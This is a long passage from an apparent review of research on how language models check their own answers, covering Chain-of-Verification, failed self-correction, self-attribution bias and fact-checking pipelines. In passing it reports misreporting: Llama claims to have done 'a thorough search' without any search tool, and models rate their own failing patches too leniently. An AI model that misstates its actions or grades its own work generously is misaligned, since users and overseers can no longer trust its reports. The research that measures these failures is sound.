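Training a model to grade each step doesn't reliably solve the problem. Sun and colleagues tested four specialised judge models, three of them built to check solutions step by step, and the four caught between 42% and 68% of the flaws. This may be because developers often label a training step as good if a model can continue from it to the correct answer. A strong model can reach the correct answer even after a bad step, so the final answer can influence how the judge grades steps through its training data.

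### Verdicts suggested by the question

A question can also suggest a verdict. Kim and Torr (2025), in *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE*, rewrote questions to favour one answer. For example, they turned a neutral question about whether the flavouring MSG is harmful into a request for evidence that it is, or that it isn't. This kind of framing usually deserves less weight than an expert's note, because the person asking may not know the answer.

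The experiments used three small open-weight models. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, Mistral-7B was right 64% of the time with the original wording and 52% with negatively biased wording. It answered only 30% of the questions correctly under all three wordings (original, positive and negative). Debate between copies of the model reduced that share to 12%, perhaps because all the copies had read the same biased question. Some of the lost accuracy may come from the scoring, since a model asked for one side's evidence may reasonably provide it.

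MoLaCE, a proposed remedy for confirmation bias, compares a model's activations on pairs of questions with opposite leanings to find a direction associated with the bias. It then steers the activations along that direction by several amounts, both forwards and backwards. At each token, it combines the resulting probabilities using weights that depend on the question. MoLaCE raised the share of questions that Mistral answered correctly under all three wordings from 30% to 59%.

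Mistral's accuracy on the original questions also rose, from 64% to 74%, so the method may do more than remove the effect of biased wording. But on the MMLU exam questions, the share that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly under all three wordings fell from 59% to 50%. The method also requires access to a model's activations, which users of most commercial models don't have.

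## Checking claims without sight of the first draft

In Kim and Torr's debates, every copy of the model had read the same leading question. One way to keep a suggestion from influencing a check is to leave it out of the context the model sees when checking. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, leaving out the model's own first draft.

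In their method, the model drafts an answer, plans questions to check the draft's claims, answers those questions, and revises the draft. The same model does every step, without a search engine or any other tool. Most of the experiments used Llama 65B, an open-weight model from 2023, so the scores are out of date. But the study is still a useful test of separation by context, because it varied what the model could see while keeping the model the same.

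| Version | What the model sees when it answers a check question | How it compares the answers with the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | The draft, the questions and its earlier answers | While writing the final answer |
| Two-step | The questions and its earlier answers | While writing the final answer |
| Factored | Only that question | While writing the final answer |
| Factor-and-revise | Only that question | In a separate prompt for each claim, before the final answer |

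(Every prompt also contains a few worked examples.)

In all four versions, the model sees the draft when it plans the questions and again when it revises.

### Where was Hillary Clinton born?

In the paper's main example, a user asks for politicians born in New York, and ChatGPT's draft includes Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg. Clinton was born in Chicago and Bloomberg in Boston. There is one simple check question for each politician, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"

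In the joint version, the model would answer with Clinton's name already in view on a list of politicians born in New York. A likely continuation is that she was born in New York. The check would then agree with the draft, and she would stay on the list. (This half of the example is hypothetical, but it is the kind of repetition that Dhuliawala and colleagues wanted to prevent.)

In the factored version, the model receives only the question about Clinton and answers "Chicago". When it revises the draft, it has both that answer and the original list, so it can remove her. Trump stays because the model answered "Queens" to the separate question about him.

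Checking claims without sight of the first draft works only if the model can correctly judge claims it got wrong in the draft. On similar questions about professions and cities, about 17% of the names in Llama's lists were right, but it answered about 70% of the individual check questions correctly. These figures measure different things, so the gap isn't a gain in accuracy, but it does show that Llama listed many false names that it could have identified as wrong. In the snowballing experiment, GPT-4 also rejected its own false factors in a new session.

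### The gain from hiding the draft

Precision is the share of listed items that are right, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For biographies, a separate model with access to reference documents estimated the share of facts that were correct.

| Task | Draft | Joint | Two-step | Factored | Factor-and-revise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists from Wikidata, precision | 17% | 29% | 36% | 32% | – |
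| Lists from Wikipedia categories, precision | 12% | 15% | 21% | 22% | – |
| Questions with several answers, F1 | 39 | 46 | – | 48 | – |
| Biographies, correct facts | 55.9% | 60.8% | – | 63.7% | 71.4% |

Asking check questions with the draft still in view (the joint version) gained 12, 3, 7 and 5 points over the draft on the four tasks. Hiding the draft (the factored version) added another 3, 7, 2 and 3 points. So on three of the four tasks, most of the improvement came before the draft was hidden.

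However, some of the joint version's gain may come from its worked examples rather than from the questions. The examples also show revised answers, which could teach the model to write shorter lists. On the Wikidata task, the average list shrank from about 3.5 names to 1.4.

In the biographies, the separate comparison added nearly 8 points, more than hiding the draft did. A correct answer to a check question helps little if the model doesn't detect that it contradicts the draft. Brown and colleagues' judges made much the same error when they counted 200 correct rows and then gave the work a failing grade.

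Asking for reasoning first didn't help with these tasks. Llama 2 70B Chat's precision on the Wikidata lists fell from 12% to 8% when it was told to think step by step. The same instruction had dramatically reduced GPT-4's errors on primes and flights, but a model can't work out a person's birthplace by reasoning.

### What the checks cost

Across the 56 questions in the Wikidata task, Llama's drafts contained about 33 correct names and 165 false ones. After two-step checking, about 21 correct and 38 false names remained. The checking removed more than a third of the correct names, though Dhuliawala and colleagues call this loss relatively small.

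The results for the biographies were better. Multiplying the average number of facts by the share that were correct gives about 9.3 correct facts and 7.3 false ones per draft. Factor-and-revise left about 8.8 correct facts and 3.5 false ones. Plain factored checking did worse than factor-and-revise on both counts, leaving 7.5 correct facts and 4.2 false ones.

The loss of correct items is harder to judge for the category lists. Joint checking removed nearly half of the correct items and factored checking about 5%, but the published counts don't all match the published precision. For two-step checking, the counts imply a precision of 49%, but the paper reports 21%.

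One of the paper's examples shows how a check can remove a true claim. The draft mentions the United States' annexation of Texas in 1845, the check question is when Texas seceded from Mexico, and the answer is 1836. The paper says the model should detect an inconsistency, but the dates are for two different events and both are right.

Checking also takes more calls to the model than the single call needed for a draft. With n check questions, the joint version needs three calls, two-step four, factored n + 3, and factor-and-revise 2n + 3. For ten questions, the last two need 13 and 23 calls. Planning the questions for a long biography takes additional calls. Many of these calls can run at the same time, so the delay grows less than the number of calls. Each baseline produced a single answer, so the comparison doesn't show how well the model would have done with the same number of calls used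 in some other way.

### Questions that bring the draft with them

Checking a claim in a fresh context doesn't remove the first draft's influence if the question repeats the claim. When asked when Fumio Kishida, the former Japanese prime minister, was born, ChatGPT correctly answered 29 July 1957. But when asked whether he was born on 27 July 1957, it said yes. It also agreed that John F. Kennedy Jr. was born in Boston, then said in the same reply that he was born at a hospital in Washington.

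Dhuliawala and colleagues measured this on the category lists:

| Check questions | Joint | Factored |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no, from a fixed template | 13% | 16% |
| Yes/no, written by the model | 15% | 19% |
| Open, written by the model | 15% | 22% |

Open questions improved precision only when the model couldn't see the draft. This makes sense, because leaving the claim out of the question achieves little if the model can still read it in the draft.

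Even when the questions are carefully worded, the draft still determines what the model checks. If the draft leaves out a politician who belongs on the list, the model won't ask about her. If the draft rests on an assumption that the model doesn't recognise as a claim, the assumption will probably go unchecked.

### Asking the model to look again

The obvious alternative, which takes much less work, is to ask the model to review its answer in the same conversation. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, using school mathematics (GSM8K) and CommonsenseQA. The model answered, reviewed its answer and then answered again, for up to two rounds. In a second version, they used the answer key to stop the process as soon as the model was right.

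| Model and questions | First answer | After one review | After two | With the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, mathematics | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, mathematics | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

Without an answer key, accuracy fell every time. Earlier studies had reported large gains from self-correction, and Huang and colleagues trace some of these gains to the use of a key. With the key, a model can't change a correct answer to a wrong one, and it gets another try when it is wrong. On five-option questions, if GPT-3.5 had guessed among the options it hadn't yet tried, two extra attempts would have fixed half its errors and raised its score from 75.8% to about 88%.

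Keeping first answers was only part of these models' problem. GPT-3.5 kept its answer to about three-quarters of the mathematics problems, and when it did change one, it more often made a correct answer wrong than the reverse. A request to review an answer may suggest that something is wrong with it. The wording of the request also mattered. After one review, Llama-2's accuracy in mathematics fell from 62% to 43.5% with one prompt, but only to 58% with another.

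Dhuliawala and colleagues did improve results without outside feedback. Their task was easier to split up, because the model can check each name in a list separately. Much of their gain also came from deleting items, whereas a model correcting its answer to a mathematics problem has to find a better one.

### Leniency towards one's own output

Later experiments compare how a model treats the same text in different places. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put an error, such as "the answer is 3" for 1 + 1, either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. The model then continued. The "blind spot" compares how often it reached the correct answer in each case:

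Blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in its own reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A model that corrects 60% of the errors in a user's message but 21% of the same errors in its own reply has a blind spot of 65%, the relative drop between the two rates. The average blind spot across 14 open-weight models without a reasoning mode was 64.5%.

Leniency may not explain all of this blind spot. A model that finds "the answer is 3" in its own reply can stop there, while a new message from a user calls for a response. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of who wrote the error from the effect of where it appears in the conversation. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed 89% of the blind spot, which suggests that many models were able to correct the error but didn't start to.

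Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. This may be because words such as "wait" and "however" are common in their training data, while they are rare in the data used to train ordinary assistants. When Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples that contained corrections, its blind spot shrank by 76%.

The errors in the main test were planted, and the models could recognise most of them. The result was much weaker for natural errors. When Tsui showed models their own uncorrected mistakes in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch many of the rest.

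In *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues asked models to rate their own work. In one experiment, models wrote patches for software bugs and then rated whether the patches were correct, and hidden tests showed whether they worked. When the patch appeared in a fresh context as part of a user's message, a working patch got a higher rating than a failing one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the model rated its patch in the next turn of the same conversation, and to 89% when it rated it in the same reply. Ratings rose most for failing patches.

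Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference by itself. The bias came mainly from the code's position in the conversation, and it was strongest when the model really had written the code. Moving a draft to a different position may therefore reduce the bias much more than telling the model to treat it as someone else's work. Longer reasoning didn't reliably reduce the bias. Tsui's result for reasoning models seems to conflict with this, but correcting a planted error is a different task from grading one's own finished work.

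*First Try Matters* (2025) found a related pattern in the chains of thought of eight reasoning models. After a model first reached a candidate answer, most of its later reflections confirmed that answer, and the share that corrected a wrong answer was mostly below 2%. This is weaker evidence of leniency than it looks, because a reflection on a correct answer has nothing to fix.

A fresh session doesn't guarantee a better review. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them.

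| Review | F1 |
|---|---|
| Fresh session, finished work only | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | 27.1% |
| Fresh session, with the original instructions | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 21.7% |

The fresh session clearly beat a second review in the same session, but it did not clearly beat a single same-session review. It came first in only one of three runs. The study is also small, and its records are incomplete. Song excluded one run of same-session reviews because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that created the result files. With that run included, the fresh session's lead over a single review would have been statistically significant. The errors were planted, so the study did not test for bias toward the model's own mistakes, and the same-session reviews may have looked better than they would in practice.

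### Training a model to check its answers

Separate calls cost money each time somebody uses the model. Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, tried to teach the habit of checking during training instead. Their method, VeriFY, builds a worked example from each of a large set of trivia questions:

1. The model answers the question.
2. A larger model writes a check question, having seen both that answer and the correct one.
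3. The first model answers the check question without seeing its original answer.
4. It answers the original question again, with only the check question and its reply in view.
5. The larger model judges whether the two answers to the original question agree. If they do, the example ends with the answer, and otherwise with a refusal to answer.

The researchers kept only examples where the first answer was right and the answers agreed, or where it was wrong and they disagreed. They then trained the first model on the whole sequence. To avoid teaching it falsehoods, they left false answers in the text but didn't train the model to produce them. In the version reported below, they also didn't train it to produce anything before the last false answer.

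The table shows results for Gemma-2-9B on TriviaQA, the source of the training questions. Knowledge probing trains a model to say "I don't know" to questions it got wrong. Self-consistency samples several answers and gives one only if at least half of them support it.

| Method | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77.0% | 22.0% | 0.9% |
| Knowledge probing | 64.3% | 6.9% | 28.8% |
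| Self-consistency | 74.0% | 11.3% | 14.6% |
| VeriFY | 74.7% | 10.0% | 15.3% |

Across all eight models, which had 2 to 12 billion parameters, this version of VeriFY reduced wrong answers by 34% to 76% and correct answers by 1 to 6 percentage points. The abstract gives a 9.7% to 53.3% reduction in wrong answers, but four of the models exceed that range. Whether VeriFY is better than knowledge probing depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. For Gemma-2-9B, knowledge probing is better if the harm from one wrong answer outweighs the benefit of about 3.4 correct answers.

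VeriFY's lead over self-consistency was small for this model and much larger for Qwen2.5-3B, which gave 14.8% correct answers with self-consistency and 52.2% with VeriFY. But Altinisik and colleagues note that the smaller Qwen and Llama models often failed to judge whether their own samples agreed, so self-consistency might do much better if a stronger model judged agreement.

The trained model abstains when its answers conflict, even if the second one is right. In one training example, its first answer is that Eisenhower was president when the *Peanuts* comic strip began in 1950. It then answers the check question correctly with Truman, identifies the conflict and abstains.

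A more basic limit is that the separation exists only in the training data. The model has learned to imitate an independent check, but in use it writes its first answer, the check question and the reply in one stream, so the first answer is in view throughout. One could test how independent these checks are by deleting the first answer before the trained model replies to its check question and measuring how often the reply changes.

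Some check questions contain the first answer. If a model thinks Toronto is the capital of Canada, one type of question asks why Toronto is the capital. Another asks which Canadian city is the seat of the national government, without mentioning Toronto. Altinisik and colleagues trained models on each of nine question types separately. Neutral rephrasing scored best overall for both models tested, but the differences were small. The filtering may have hidden the harm from leading questions, because it removed any example in which such a question led the model to repeat its mistake.

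All the training questions asked for short facts. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts, VeriFY reduced the share of questions Gemma-2-9B answered wrongly from 46.7% to 25.9%.

### Mistakes that survive a fresh context

Llama got about 30% of its check questions wrong even when it answered them in a separate context. Hiding the draft doesn't remove falsehoods the model learned in training. For example, when models got Sadi and colleagues' obscure questions wrong, they nearly always got them wrong again in a new session. Worse, if the draft and the check share a mistake, a reader may reasonably take their agreement as confirmation.

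A different model might have different false beliefs. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared models that checked their own answers, those of other models in the same family and those of other families. The study covers 37 models and nine sets of questions. It measures the benefit of a checker as follows:

Verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

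Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and a checker accepts 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. The checker accepts 54 right answers and 12 wrong ones out of every 100, so 82% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 22 points. If it also accepted 90% of the wrong answers, there would be no gain.

The gains from checking were smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from other model families. The gains shrank as the checking model's solutions became more similar to those of the model it checked. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families.

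Part of this pattern may come from the answers rather than the checkers. A model that is right 90% of the time leaves at most 10 points to gain, and its few mistakes are probably hard for any checker to spot. The answers it checks from other model families are often weaker. Another reason is that some models have already checked their answers while solving the problem. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of the Qwen3 models' solutions and 73% of the DeepSeek models', compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

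But a different model isn't better for every purpose. When Altinisik and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B on examples generated by Qwen2.5-7B, it declined to answer only 1.5% of questions, compared with about 15% when they trained it on examples it had generated itself. Training on examples of Qwen's uncertainty apparently does little to teach Gemma which questions it can't answer.

Lu and colleagues used the same sampling settings and length limit for every pair, but that doesn't equalize the computation, since the models range from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. A fair test would give a self-check and a check by another model the same amount of computation, and would also try using that amount to generate more answers from the first model. Huang and colleagues made one comparison of this kind with copies of GPT-3.5, using nine responses per mathematics problem. A debate between three copies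 got 83.0% of the problems right, while a majority vote got 88.2%.

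## Separating evidence from verdict in fact-checking systems

The checks in the previous section relied mostly on what models had learned in training. Fact-checking systems search for outside documents, which can correct something false that a model learned. Most also divide the work into stages, so their designers can separate evidence from verdict at several points.

### Four steps where a leaning can enter

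A typical fact-checking pipeline has four steps, and a model's prior leaning can affect each of them. *Towards Robust Fact-Checking* (2025) uses four separate agents to split the claim, write queries, find evidence and give the verdict. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) instead describes three stages, and the model writes its justification and verdict together in the last one.

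1. **Split the claim.** A model divides it into parts that can be checked separately. A model that doubts the claim might turn "was then the longest" into "is the longest", which is easier to refute.
2. **Search.** A model writes a query and a search engine returns passages. A query such as "bridge opened 1928" will favour pages that mention that year.
3. **Label the evidence.** A model marks each passage as supporting the claim, contradicting it or neither. It might count "built in the late 1920s" as support, even though the bridge could have opened later.
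4. **Decide.** A model or a fixed rule turns the labels into a verdict. A model can disregard the labels, much as Brown and colleagues' judges disregarded their own checks.

### Slanting the search

Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, deliberately slanted the search in HerO, an open fact-checking system that came second in a 2024 competition. HerO first has Llama 3.1 write several imaginary fact-checking articles about the claim. It uses them to search a store of sentences, since a real article about the claim will probably share words with an imaginary one. For each retrieved sentence, a model then writes a question that the sentence answers. The last step uses these question-answer pairs to choose a verdict of "Supported", "Refuted", "Not Enough Evidence" or "Conflicting Evidence/Cherrypicking".

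The imaginary articles can contain false statements, but the verdict step never receives the articles. One false claim was that a US congressman had been part of a company that paid $75 million over hospice fraud. When asked to support it, Llama named a different company in each of three articles, and none was the company in the retrieved evidence. A model writing in one stream could have used these invented details as its evidence.

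The researchers used 500 claims from AVeriTeC, a dataset of real claims with evidence and verdicts from human annotators. They compared HerO's ordinary prompt with prompts that asked for an article supporting the claim, refuting it or giving a balanced view. They kept all the later steps the same.

Bakke and Heggelund measured the overlap between two searches by Jaccard similarity, the number of documents in both sets of results divided by the number in either. It ranged from 0.42 for supporting and refuting prompts to 0.56 for refuting and balanced prompts. They conclude that about half the documents were unique to each prompt, which is somewhat too high. If two searches return 100 documents each and have a similarity of 0.42, they share about 59, so 41% of each set is unique. At 0.56, 28% is unique.

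The results differed because the articles used different words, and occasionally because Llama refused to write one. Asked to support the claim that 5G causes COVID-19, it replied that it couldn't help. With the supporting prompt, it refused at least once for 94 of the 500 claims, compared with two for the refuting prompt. These refusals can explain only a little of the difference in search results, since they made up about 5% of the articles. But they bias the system before it has any evidence, because Llama more readily writes an article against a controversial claim than one for it.

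The verdicts changed much less. The table gives the number of claims, calculated from the published percentages.

| Verdict | Ordinary prompt | Supporting | Refuting | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 142 | 162 | 142 | 141 |
| Refuted | 334 | 314 | 330 | 334 |
| Not enough evidence | 12 | 12 | 12 | 16 |
| Conflicting | 12 | 12 | 16 | 9 |

The total for each verdict moved by no more than 20 claims, or 4 percentage points, but changes in opposite directions cancel out in these totals. On the hospice claim, the four prompts led to three different verdicts, and the AVeriTeC score suggests that this wasn't an isolated case. That score gives credit for a correct verdict only if the evidence is also good enough. With the refuting prompt, it fell from 0.518 to 0.49, or by about 14 claims, though no total moved by more than four claims. The average evidence score didn't change, so the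 system probably changed its verdict on more claims than the totals show.

### Robust verdicts or stored knowledge?

Bakke and Heggelund interpret the small shifts as a sign that the verdict step is robust to differences in evidence. The verdict step may instead hardly use the evidence and rely on what the model learned in training.

They tested this stored knowledge by asking Llama for verdicts without documents. Llama answered "Not Enough Evidence" for 235 claims (47%), while the full system gave that answer for 12. The two agreed on only 31.2% of claims, compared with about 25% expected by chance given how often each used the four labels. On the 232 claims where Llama gave a verdict other than "Not Enough Evidence" or "Conflicting", the two agreed about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. So the model's stored knowledge may have influenced the full system's verdicts, but it doesn't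 appear to have determined most of them.

The test may miss some leanings, though. One claim was that Sean Connery had written to Steve Jobs refusing to appear in an Apple commercial. Llama wrote that it had done "a thorough search", although it had no search tool, and that the claim seemed to be unsubstantiated. It evidently leaned towards "Refuted", but it answered "Not Enough Evidence". The probabilities it gave to "Supported" and "Refuted" would be a better measure, as in Wan and colleagues' work.

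A third explanation, that the slanted prompts didn't make the evidence very one-sided, seems more likely than either of these. Every version searched the same store, which Bakke and Heggelund describe as sentences from fact-checking sites. A search based on a supportive article can still find a sentence that debunks the claim. In the hospice example, the same two sentences were among the first four pieces of evidence for every prompt. The researchers didn't measure how much of the retrieved evidence supported each claim, so we don't know whether truly one-sided evidence would sway the verdict. One could test this by giving the verdict step only the supporting passages, then only the contradicting ones, then none.

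### Judges that recognise mixed evidence

HerO gave only 24 claims one of its two undecided verdicts, while the annotators gave one to 73. Haoran Xu studied this underuse of undecided verdicts in *Cherry-pick Override*, focusing on claims with substantial evidence on both sides. The judges in that study received the annotators' evidence, so a poor search couldn't explain their mistakes.

The main test used 285 AVeriTeC claims, of which the annotators had labelled 150 as conflicting, 35 as lacking evidence and 100 as supported or refuted. A second set, VitaminC-Mixed, had 250 claims whose mixed evidence was made by joining sentences from before and after an edit to a Wikipedia article. Some of these may not be real conflicts, because the later sentence may simply be more up to date.

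The table shows how often judges called a conflicting claim "supported" or "refuted". The detailed instructions explained when to answer "conflicting", told judges not to reduce such cases to "refuted" and gave three examples. The neutral instructions gave only a brief description of each label.

| Judge | AVeriTeC, detailed instructions | AVeriTeC, neutral instructions | VitaminC-Mixed, detailed instructions |
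|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29% | 63% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30% | 64% | 38% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48% | 63% | 24% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21% | 59% | 36% |

Xu then asked each judge, in a fresh context, whether the evidence contained both material support and material refutation, with a quotation for each. GPT-5.6 Terra recognised the conflict in 29 of the 44 claims where it had given a one-sided verdict, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45. They wrongly reported conflict in only 8% and 12%, respectively, of the one-sided claims they had judged correctly. The other two judges often missed conflicts they had reported earlier, so their answers couldn't be used.

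These results show that the judges could often recognise mixed evidence when asked about it, even where they gave a one-sided verdict. The new question drew attention to the conflict, so the results don't show that the judges had noticed it when they gave their verdicts.

The judges had to write a short explanation before the verdict, and that explanation may have determined the verdict. Xu examined the probabilities at the point where gpt-oss-120b wrote its verdict. In all 57 cases where it gave a one-sided verdict on a conflicting claim, "conflicting" was not among the 20 most likely tokens, so the decision was no longer open by then, even though the verdict came last in the output.

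It is uncertain how many of these verdicts were mistakes. When two people labelled 20 of the claims using the same written guidelines, one marked three as conflicting and the other marked two, with none in common.

### Proposing a verdict and authorising it

Xu suggests that a model should only propose a verdict, and that a separate procedure should decide whether the system may issue it. This is separation by rule. In the test, three older models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini) voted on a verdict. In a separate call, a validator split the claim into parts and labelled the evidence for each as supporting, refuting, mixed or insufficient. The rule then had two checks, which the paper calls channels:

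- If the panel proposed "supported" or "refuted" but the validator had labelled any part as mixed, the verdict became "conflicting".
- If the proposed verdict was still one-sided and the panel's average confidence was below a threshold, the system issued no verdict.

One claim was that "chain migration" lets a person bring dozens of relatives to the United States. According to the evidence, nobody can directly sponsor an aunt, uncle or cousin, but a naturalised citizen can sponsor a parent, who can later sponsor the citizen's siblings.

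A one-stream judge gives its explanation, verdict and confidence in one reply. The three panel members worked this way, and their joint verdict was "refuted", with 91% confidence. This verdict reflects the ban on direct sponsorship but not the indirect route. The validator labelled part of the claim as mixed, so the rule changed the verdict to "conflicting" regardless of the panel's confidence. Any reader who still prefers "refuted" can see which label changed the verdict and dispute that label.

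Confidence alone does not identify these cases well. The panel refuted "face masks cause hypoxia" with 96% confidence, although the evidence included a qualification about prolonged N95 use by people with lung disease. Its confidence averaged 90% when it gave one-sided verdicts on conflicting claims and 93% when its one-sided verdicts were correct.

| Procedure | One-sided verdicts on 150 conflicting claims | Correct verdicts on 100 one-sided claims |
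|---|---|---|
| Panel majority | 28 | 78 |
| "Conflicting" if any panel member says so | 15 | 67 |
| Confidence of at least 90% | 16 | 65 |
| Validator check only | 15 | 65 |
| Validator check and confidence of at least 85% | 13 | 64 |
| Validator check and confidence of at least 90% | 9 | 56 |

The validator check removed 13 one-sided verdicts on conflicting claims, but it also removed 13 correct verdicts. One of the correct verdicts was that Ruth Bader Ginsburg was known for a gruelling fitness regime. The evidence strongly supported this, but the validator had labelled a minor part of the claim as mixed.

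This trade-off looks much worse on an ordinary mix of claims, because the test included many conflicting claims by design. Of the 500 claims in AVeriTeC's development set, only 38 are conflicting, while 427 are labelled as supported or refuted. At the same rates, the check would prevent about three one-sided verdicts on conflicting claims and lose about 56 correct verdicts. The check would be worth using only where a misleadingly firm verdict does far more harm than a missing one.

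The validator also did no better than the simpler rule of answering "conflicting" if any panel member did, which needs no extra call. The two checks together did not clearly beat confidence alone. When each procedure issued one-sided verdicts on 28.8% of all claims, the error rate among those verdicts was 22.0% with both checks and 20.7% with confidence alone. At 25.6%, the error rate was lower with both checks. Xu presents the procedure as a way to study the problem, not as a solution.

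When a rule decided the verdict from the labels, without the panel, accuracy on one-sided claims fell from 78% to 39%, because the rule gave a minor detail as much weight as the main point.

### One prompt or two

Xu also compared a single prompt with staged prompts on the same claims. In the staged version, the judge first listed the evidence for and against the claim, without being asked for a verdict. It then received the claim, the evidence, its list and the original instructions for giving a verdict in a fresh context. The table gives the single-prompt results first, then the staged results.

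| Judge | One-sided verdicts on conflicting claims | "Conflicting" verdicts on one-sided claims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29%, 18% | 9%, 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30%, 22% | 5%, 8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48%, 39% | 4%, 4% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 22%, 25% | 18%, 13% |

Staging helped three of the four judges on conflicting claims, but it also made GPT-5.6 Terra much more likely to label other claims "conflicting" by mistake. With staging, GPT-5.6 Terra avoided 17 one-sided verdicts and added 11 false "conflicting" ones. Only gpt-oss-120b improved without getting measurably worse on other claims. For Mistral Small 4, chance could explain both changes.

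Staging corrected some errors and introduced others, which these averages do not show. It corrected 30 of gpt-oss-120b's 72 one-sided verdicts on conflicting claims, but the staged version made 58 such errors in total, so about 16 were new. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation, since 22% of the verdicts differed when Xu ran the same model with the same single prompt through two hosting services.

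The judges had their reasoning modes turned off or set to a minimum, so staging may make less difference to a judge that reasons at length first. The comparison also started with evidence that people had already collected, so it doesn't show whether staging would improve a system that had to find its own.

### Do required output fields help?

Software often needs a model's answer in a fixed format, such as JSON, which puts each piece of information in a named field. A designer can require the model to write its evidence or reasoning in the first field and its verdict in the last. Most research on such formats uses mathematics, science and logic problems rather than fact-checking.

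*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested ten models with four formats that put the reasoning before the answer. Without software to enforce the format, the six open-weight models were on average 1 to 7 percentage points less accurate than when they answered freely. Three newer commercial models gained 1 to 3 points, while the older GPT-5-nano lost about 5.

For the open-weight models, answering freely and then converting the answer in a second call removed most of the loss. The two-call method significantly improved accuracy over the single call in 42 of 72 comparisons and reduced it in two, but used about twice as many tokens.

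Larger forms can reduce accuracy more. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) had models fill in a long JSON form with fields for understanding the problem, known values, the approach and checked steps, followed by the answer. On 100 hard mathematics problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89% with or without the form, but Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 89% to 53%, largely because it ran out of space. GPT-4o-mini fell from 62% to 34%, and the loss remained even with four times as much space. Reasoning freely before filling in the form recovered 80% of the loss for Haiku and 87% for GPT-4o-mini.

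Haiku 4.5's score did not drop in Lee and colleagues' tests, where the form had only two fields, so the length of the form probably matters more than JSON itself. Fan also found that GPT-4o-mini scored 51% when it only had to write valid JSON, but 10% when it had to submit its answer through a function call, where it usually wrote no reasoning first. Fan cites a 2026 study by Yuan and colleagues that found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios, so large losses may occur only with long forms and problems near the limit of a model's ability.

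A reasoning field can also keep a model from committing to an answer too early. Lee and colleagues found that on logic puzzles, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano often began a free-form answer by filling in a solution table before working through the clues. With a JSON reasoning field, it reasoned first, and its accuracy rose by about 8 points.

These experiments compare formats but don't test the order of the fields. *Thinking Out of Order* (2026) changed the order and found that ordinary language models became much less accurate when they had to answer before reasoning. Diffusion models, which can fill in a text out of order, kept their accuracy.

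Putting the reasons first doesn't always help. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), a judge model's scores agreed better with people's when it gave the score before the explanation. With the score first, the researchers could leave out the explanation, which cut each judgment from about 150 tokens to 10. Scoring a short text may need little written reasoning. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) required models to draw a diagram of causes before answering a causal question. This helped some models, but for some without a reasoning mode it became a formatting exercise and could make their answers worse.

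### Errors that pass between stages

Dividing the work introduces new sources of error. *Reasoning-CV* (2025) points out that if a claim is split wrongly, the final verdict can be wrong even when the system judges every part correctly. Suppose a system splits "The minister resigned because of the scandal" into "the minister resigned" and "there was a scandal". It no longer checks why the minister resigned, so it could correctly judge both parts true and still accept the claim when the real reason was illness.

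Errors can also compound in systems that call a claim true only if they judge every part of it true. If a true claim has five parts and such a system judges each correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, it will accept the claim only 59% of the time.

Splitting claims can help if done carefully. *Towards Robust Fact-Checking* cites work by Wang and Shu in which splitting claims by their logical structure made searches more precise and reduced the errors passed between steps. But a method that suits one kind of text may fail on another. According to *Stick to What You Know* (2026), when a widely used splitting prompt designed for biographies is applied to answers on general topics, it often produces claims that no outside source could verify.

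Later stages may also lack context they need. One of Xu's claims was that Nigeria had spent 29 of its 60 years under military rule. The evidence gave two periods of 13 and 16 years, which add up to 29. The panel accepted the claim, but the validator labelled one of the periods as mixed, probably because no source stated the total. Under the rule, the system then withheld a correct verdict.

The validator's labels may also share the panel's bias, because the validator, Claude Haiku 4.5, was also one of the three panel members. It flagged only 13 of the panel's 28 one-sided verdicts on conflicting claims. Requiring at least 90% confidence then stopped six of the other 15, but the system issued the remaining nine.
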